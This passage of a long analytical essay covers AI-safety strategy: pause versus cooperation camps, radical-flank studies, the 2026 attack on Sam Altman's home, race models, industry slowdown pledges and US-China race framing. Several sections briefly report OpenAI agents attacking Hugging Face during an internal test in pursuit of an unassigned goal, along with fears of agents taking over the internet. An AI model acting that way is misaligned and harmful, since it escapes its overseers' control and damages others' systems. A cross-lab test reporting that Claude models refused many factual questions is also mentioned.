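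Some people belong to both camps. One reader expected the campaign against racing to fail, so they were looking for ways to make a race less deadly, but they supported the campaign in case it succeeded. Amodei, who didn't sign in 2025, was calling for slower development by September 2026.

Other critics said that Tegmark had left out a division within Camp B, between people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once it was safe. Several readers replied that this division makes no practical difference yet, because both groups want a moratorium now and can argue about when to lift it after they have one. These readers said that the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI differ in this way but are currently on the same side.

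A more serious worry is that the post could help create the camps it describes. One reader thought the distinction was worth making but objected that a title asking people which side they are on encourages polarisation. The discussion lends this some support, since within a few comments a disagreement about strategy had turned into an argument about who was lying. Someone proposed a third group, who would fund both approaches because they don't know which will work. Another reader called that group fake, arguing that nearly everyone who claims the position really supports racing. A third reader replied that the majority doesn't define a group, just as a group whose members are 90% male isn't a male group.

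Tegmark's defenders consider some division necessary. One reader disliked polarisation, but not as much as the prospect of losing loved ones. The reader argued that the label "AI safety" had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who want to build it. The two groups' plans would have very different results, so voters and officials need to tell them apart. Tegmark says even senior decision-makers often ask him only whether he is for or against AI.

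His division works better for proposals than for people. A safety standard is either legally binding or not, and the difference matters a great deal. But a person may support a binding law, work at a company that lobbies against it, and doubt that it will pass, so assigning them to a camp reveals little about them.

### The case for cooperation

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists shared one community, where Exxon and Greenpeace staff went to the same parties and a bored climate activist might go into the coal business. He thought AI safety was much like this, since two of its biggest research teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Many readers wondered why people who feared AI didn't treat the companies building it the way environmentalists treat Exxon. Alexander took the question seriously but concluded that the case for opposing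 the companies was weak.

Alexander's first reason was that shaming hurts the companies capable of shame, which at the time he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies might overtake them. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. A four-year delay might not be worth a less careful developer, but he admitted that a thirty-year delay might be, because researchers could learn so much about safety in the meantime. So the argument depends on how much time a campaign would gain and how much worse the next company would be. It also applies mainly to shaming, since a national law would bind every company in the country. Alexander objected to national laws for a different reason, which was that they wouldn't bind China.

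He also thought that safety researchers had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, which researchers must be able to run to study how they misbehave. Companies might also agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or help draft regulations.

Alexander's last concern was recruitment. Most AI researchers worked outside safety and were neutral or friendly towards it. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. The safety field would then struggle to recruit people with the skills it needs. This is the most concrete version of the complaint about division, because it predicts how a specific group would react.

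One of Tegmark's readers, who leaned towards Camp A, had a more practical objection. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide treaty in their book, but this reader thought they had barely considered how governments would agree on one while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan. The reader would have found a narrower proposal more convincing, such as one modelled on the New START nuclear treaty or the 2015 agreement with Iran. This criticism applies to one plan for opposing the companies, and campaigners could answer it with a better plan.

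### The case for opposition

People who favour opposition mostly believe that cooperation has already been tried for a long time. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about advanced AI, and each new company gave the others one more rival to keep up with. Alexander himself acknowledged this history. Supporters of cooperation can reply that without these companies, people with no interest in safety would be leading the field. But almost any company could use that reply to excuse its behaviour, so it needs independent support.

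Opponents also argue that insiders lend the companies legitimacy. A company that employs respected safety researchers can point to them when legislators ask whether it is being careful. In the replies to Tegmark, one reader described the choice as whether alignment research is worth doing even though it might provide "cover for racing". Good research may provide better cover, because it makes the company more credible whether or not managers act on it.

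Access to managers doesn't guarantee influence over them. The engineers who warned about the Challenger's seals had the data and spoke to the right people, and the launch still went ahead. An outsider would have known less about the seals but could have gone to the newspapers.

Insiders also find it harder to speak freely. One employee was afraid to sign Tegmark's statement, and a former OpenAI employee described how staff searched papers for unflattering findings. Some current employees have spoken out, including OpenAI staff who supported SB 1047 and company employees who published a letter in July 2026, so one of Tegmark's readers went too far in claiming that generally only former employees had. Still, it is usually easier to criticise an employer after leaving, and Coxon gave his public warning when he resigned from Anthropic.

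People outside the companies face pressures too, though, and someone who leaves a company usually takes on new ones. Campaign groups need attention and donations, and Tegmark's claim about 95% of Americans shows that outsiders can also exaggerate. Much of the independent research depends on a single funder.

### What would settle it?

The best evidence for cooperation would be cases where a safety team made its company delay, change or cancel a profitable product. The size of the team or its budget wouldn't show this, because a company might pay for both to protect its reputation. People who favor opposing the companies would need cases where a company gave in to a protest, lawsuit or law after refusing the same request from its own staff. Both kinds of case will be hard to find, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments and tend to present concessions as their own idea.

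The charge that insiders can't speak honestly is easier to test. Independent researchers and company employees could examine the same model, and a third group could compare how many serious faults each reported. Medical researchers have similarly compared drug trials funded by manufacturers with other trials. Someone could test Alexander's fear about recruitment by asking young AI researchers, before and after a confrontational campaign, whether they would consider working on safety.

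The evidence so far is only suggestive. The pause letter accused the companies of racing out of control, but two months later their leaders signed a statement about extinction with many of the letter's signers, so at least one public confrontation didn't end cooperation. Applications to MATS also surged during years that included protests and calls for a ban. Both facts count somewhat against Alexander's fear, but the letter was fairly polite, and MATS applicants are already interested in safety, while Alexander was worried about people who aren't. The letter also isn't evidence that opposition works, because no company paused.

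### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Cooperation and opposition might work better together than either would alone. An insider who asks for more testing may be taken more seriously if protesters are demanding that the company close. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement.

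In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

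That last result matters for AI because most campaigners are more radical in their demands than in their tactics. PauseAI holds peaceful protests and circulates petitions, and the 2025 statement makes an extreme demand, but people support it by signing a web page. If the experiments are a good guide, a call for prohibition won't by itself make a modest testing law more attractive.

Radical tactics can also reduce support for a movement. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which participants gave less support to movements that used tactics such as blocking roads or vandalising property. In five of the six, participants also became less supportive of the cause itself. The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measured different things. An observer may think less of both the people blocking a road and their cause,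 while preferring a moderate group to them more strongly than before.

Evidence from a real protest suggests small effects. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no control group that hadn't heard of the protest, so other news that week could have contributed.

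There seems to be no comparable study of AI protest. The result could well differ, because the contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart. Most British adults had known of Friends of the Earth for decades, but few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI or the Center for AI Safety, so they may blame all three for what one of them does.

### Threats and violence

Some hostility towards AI companies has gone beyond protest to threats and violence. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices because of a threat, allegedly from someone previously associated with Stop AI. On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the house of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, with a petrol bomb. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the accused had travelled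 from Texas intending to kill Altman. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that the man then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder. Nobody was hurt. Police also investigated a separate shooting at the house and detained two suspects, but Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* reported that it was unclear whether the incidents were connected.

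The case has not reached trial. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the accused's hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the accused's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

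If the documents are his, the evidence that he feared extinction from AI is strong. Local News Matters (2026) reports that officers found a text called "Your Last Warning" that allegedly advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay on his blog in which he predicted humanity's extinction and praised the warrior willing to kill for his ideas.

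The claim that other people's rhetoric drove the accused to act is so far only an allegation. In a blog post after the attack, Altman wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home* reports that he mentioned an "incendiary article" about him, and that someone had told him it made his position more dangerous at a time of great anxiety about AI. But none of these reports shows that the accused had read the article. The idea that AI could cause extinction also did not come only from campaigners, since Altman himself had signed the statement on extinction in 2023. Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reports that in the same post he called fear about AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

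Frightening claims about AI clearly don't make most people violent. More than 134,000 people have signed the call for a prohibition, and hardly any of them can have turned violent. The claims could still help push a few unstable or angry people towards violence, and the small number of attackers doesn't rule that out. To find out, investigators would need to know what the accused read, when his views changed and whether he would have found some other cause.

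The campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Stop AI said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for" and that the accused had never been one of its activists. In December 2025 he had written on its Discord server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. Like Transformer, PauseAI argued that peaceful campaigning makes violence less likely. This is plausible, but the accused had access to a peaceful campaign and it apparently didn't stop him.

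The attack may have hurt the moderates anyway. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, the same label that journalists give to Hinton and Amodei. A reader who knows only that label can't distinguish the moderates from the attacker. Campaigners can't control headlines, but they can avoid language like Sherman's remark about burning down the labs. They can do so without softening their estimate of the danger, because predicting that AI may kill everyone is different from suggesting that someone should attack a laboratory.

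## Has fear driven AI companies apart or brought them together?

Fear has both driven AI companies apart and brought them together. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and similar distrust later led to more competitors. In 2026 the companies became afraid of their own systems, and their leaders called for slower AI development within hours of one another. So far they have done much less than they have agreed on, and by early December 2026 they had announced no joint limit on how fast any of them could develop AI.

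### Did the warnings create the competitors?

An essay in the magazine Palladium accuses "AI Doomers" of creating the thing they fear. It argues that they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading companies by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful.

The charge is weakest for DeepMind, because its founders already wanted to build AI. They met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky, but they might well have found the money elsewhere. One founder, Shane Legg, did tell LessWrong in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century.

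The records support the charge much better for OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI launched that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, so it may have been selected to support one side, but Altman wrote it years before the dispute.

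The same fear then divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017, while they were negotiating who would control the organisation, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AI dictatorship. Sutskever shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason he objected to a structure that would have let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018 and started his own AI company in 2023.

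Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, but Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains the founding mostly by what he hoped to achieve. He thought the size of the danger depended on how people built AI, and a careful company could improve the whole industry by example. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He offers no figures, and he has an interest in defending the company he runs. He concedes that a leading company speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

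AI companies would still have raced without the warnings, though the race might have started later. Google set up a neural-network research team in 2011, and Facebook hired LeCun to lead an AI laboratory in 2013. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither company needed a fear of extinction to invest in AI. But Google had not opened its best chatbots to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic has said that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of AI, thus made it harder for others to hold back. Nobody can say how much time was lost, or whether the safety research these companies funded made up for it.

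### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how rivalry could make AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

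A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. If it cuts them by just enough, its project succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

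*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can discourage the rival only by keeping its own safety level at or below *d*/*e*. Going lower would add danger without improving its chance of winning, so it settles at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result. The teams could reach this level through a series of small cuts, with the rival reducing its precautions to overtake and the leader reducing its own to get back in front, until overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

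With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, and only the enmity differs.

The paper also gives formulas for the average danger when capabilities vary at random. The next table applies them to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

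| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | None |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in this model because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to take a desperate risk. More competitors make the race more dangerous. Under full enmity and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83% with five teams. If the model is right and the warnings added companies to the race, the warnings did harm, regardless of the founders' intentions.

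The exact percentages depend on assumptions that don't hold for real companies. In the model, teams run a single race with one winner, make one choice each and can't negotiate. They all have the same level of enmity, and precautions always slow them down. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on that last assumption being false, since a company whose safety record attracts good engineers may become faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. This is reasonable for human extinction but not for an accident that mainly damages the company responsible.

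Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to cover every reason to prefer winning, including money, so the name is slightly misleading. They recommend reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs," but two executives can be friends and still run a dangerous race if their companies' value depends on finishing first.

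### Fear of the rival and fear of the disaster

Fear can make the race safer or more dangerous in this model, because *e* is a team's loss if a rival wins divided by its loss if there is a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 60 and a disaster at 0. Losing the race costs it 40 and a disaster costs it 100, so *e* is 0.4. If warnings lead the team to believe that a disaster would be much worse, say −100, then a disaster costs it 200 and *e* falls to 0.2. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster drops from 50% to zero. But if warnings instead lead the team to believe that its rival would abuse its power, so that it values the rival's success at only 20, *e* rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

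A warning that anyone could lose control of AI gives companies a reason to cooperate, whereas a warning that the wrong people will control it gives them a reason to compete. OpenAI's founders believed both warnings. Because they feared extinction and distrusted Google, they started an organisation that was devoted to safety but also competed with Google.

Other models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster restrains companies. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't, because both sides would suffer whoever caused the catastrophe. Its size therefore doesn't affect whether a company moves first or waits, and only the fear of coming second does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more hopeful result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms choosing how fast to advance. In their model, the firms can keep racing for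 ever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they don't know each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, while companies that have to keep a bargain for months need to see whether a rival is breaking it.

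### Cooperation that cost little

The companies were already cooperating on safety when their leaders called for a slowdown, but mostly in ways that didn't threaten anyone's lead. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement should help them avoid one another's mistakes, but it doesn't oblige any of them to delay a model.

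In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test more thoroughly. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue, so the commercial dispute did not end their cooperation on safety. But the tests covered models that were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased model or delay a release.

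A pause would have required a much larger sacrifice. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

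The new policy follows the same logic as the model, in which a leader can do more on safety when it is further ahead. This is a reasonable response to the danger that a company pausing alone would let a less careful one take the lead. But the promise gives rivals little assurance, because it applies only when it is easy to keep and not in a close race, when the model predicts the greatest danger.

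### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

By June 2026 Anthropic was talking about a slowdown again, this time by everyone. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI took a different view that week, saying that democratic governments should make the rules, not private companies acting alone.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief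 scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, though they didn't ask for an immediate one. They blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the difficulty of slowing down alone. Although they stood to gain from beating one another, they described the race as a shared problem. Their request also fits the model, in which each team would accept a safer race but would be at too great a disadvantage if it were the only one taking full precautions.

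On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but instead of using it against a rival, he wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

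His plan had three steps:

- Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except for sensitive information. Infobae also pointed out that letting other people watch is not the same as slowing down. But Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that outside observation might have to come first, because a company is unlikely to keep to a shared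 limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other company heads answered Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow down within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. They did not all agree to the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test.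 Musk had also launched xAI after signing the 2023 pause letter.

Fear of their own systems was probably not the companies' only motive. Congressional elections were 51 days away, voters were alarmed, and Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know they were only seeking rules that suited them. This was a fair test, since a company that fears its own models can slow down by itself, but that is also the sacrifice that competition makes hardest.

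### Cooperation or collusion?

Six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cited the exchange on 12 September and the July statement. They objected to rivals agreeing among themselves on a slower pace, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption from competition law.

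Competitors who agree to limit competition for the sake of safety can still break competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because competition law doesn't let a trade body argue that competition itself is harmful, and only Congress can make such an exception. The AI companies' best reply is probably that they made no agreement, since competitors may lawfully reach similar decisions independently. But if that reply is convincing, their statements are weaker evidence of cooperation.

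Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they might use it to stifle competition. Competition law could therefore prevent the kind of cooperation the paper recommends. It would also complicate the paper's other remedy, mergers, which would concentrate power in a way that many people worried about AI oppose.

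Critics also ask who would benefit. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that regulation would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. It adds that METR, the research group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but these ties are a good reason to have several evaluators with different funders. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

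The audits Amodei proposes would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which supports the charge that his proposals favour incumbents. His proposed compulsory wait before using a new model to develop the next would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. But if they all had to wait equally long, the wait could also help whichever was ahead stay there. The proposals could reduce the danger and still benefit Anthropic.

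### What followed

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that by the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The most concrete change was at Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay he put at six weeks or more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and align it more closely with human values, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

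Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects at the company continued while pretraining of its next model was delayed. As a trial, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law that would make every frontier company wait about 60 to 90 days, but he considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

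This delay is better evidence of restraint than the September statements, because Anthropic gave up time and didn't make the delay conditional on its rivals. But it is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It also reports that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it listed its shares on 19 November, and that its products kept arriving on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently didn't think it would ruin the company.

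thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how much better its models had become at predicting text during pretraining, and asked other companies to do the same so that everyone could measure the pace of progress. This would make capabilities more public, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safer than private knowledge when enmity is moderate but can be more dangerous when enmity is high. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. These limits would change the race more than a six-week delay would, but they were still only a proposal.

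Staff seem more willing than their employers to slow down. According to Axios reporting that Ya Libnan reposted, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting.

On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to have its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of the year. The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines cover supervision, and each company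 can still choose its own pace.

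## Does talk of a race with China make cooperation harder?

Talk of an AI race has probably made cooperation between the United States and China harder, but most of the evidence is indirect. American companies and officials who oppose limits on AI often say that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Critics call this race framing, meaning that it describes AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. It hasn't stopped the two governments from talking, but so far they have announced little that would slow either down.

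### How talk could start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of both an actual race, which might tempt people to cut corners on safety, and talk of one. They worried that the talk could help bring a race about. For example, American officials might wrongly conclude that China is racing to build the most powerful AI, and respond by spending more, relaxing the rules and ending sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials, who had mainly wanted AI for factories and hospitals, might then decide that they had better race too. A few years later the Americans' belief would be true, and they would seem to have been right from the start.

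The Cold War is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. American intelligence soon found that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles. The United States then built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union eventually caught up. The build-up might have happened without talk of a gap, and the same doubt applies to any claim that talk caused a race.

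*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that people can turn the race into cooperation only if they stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. In Tajfel's experiments, schoolboys gave up money to put their group further ahead of another. A government that judges its AI policy by the size of its lead over China may similarly accept more danger for its own citizens. The comparison is limited, however, because governments sometimes have reason to fear each other and the schoolboys did not.

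Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the race is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the stronger versions of the story circulate almost only in the West. According to the passage, the race that does exist is mostly between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

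### Is China racing?

Public documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

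The evidence has gaps, though. A government might not publish its most ambitious military plans. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, partly because the United States restricts their sale, so it would make little sense for them to put all their resources into enormous models. They may be racing less because they can't keep up, and supporters of the restrictions could call that a success.

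Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking China. However, China could change its policy before Washington noticed.

### Who spread the idea in Washington?

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced what followed in a 2026 study of technology companies as "power brokers", which one of them summarised for Transformer. Many of the people who warned of losing to China also wanted something from the government.

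| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
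| 2024 | A campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | California's safety bill SB 1047 would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over China's autocratic AI | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |

Altman made his claim to intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used similar arguments and won large contracts. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told Donald Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI war".

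People can sincerely hold a belief they benefit from, and the belief can be true. The speakers' interests are a reason to check their claims about China, but they don't show that the claims are false. The study's authors aren't neutral either. Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised race framing since at least 2018, a co-author edits Transformer, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, appears in the events the study describes. The study shows convincingly who used the argument and what they stood to gain. It is harder to tell how many decisions would have gone differently without the argument.

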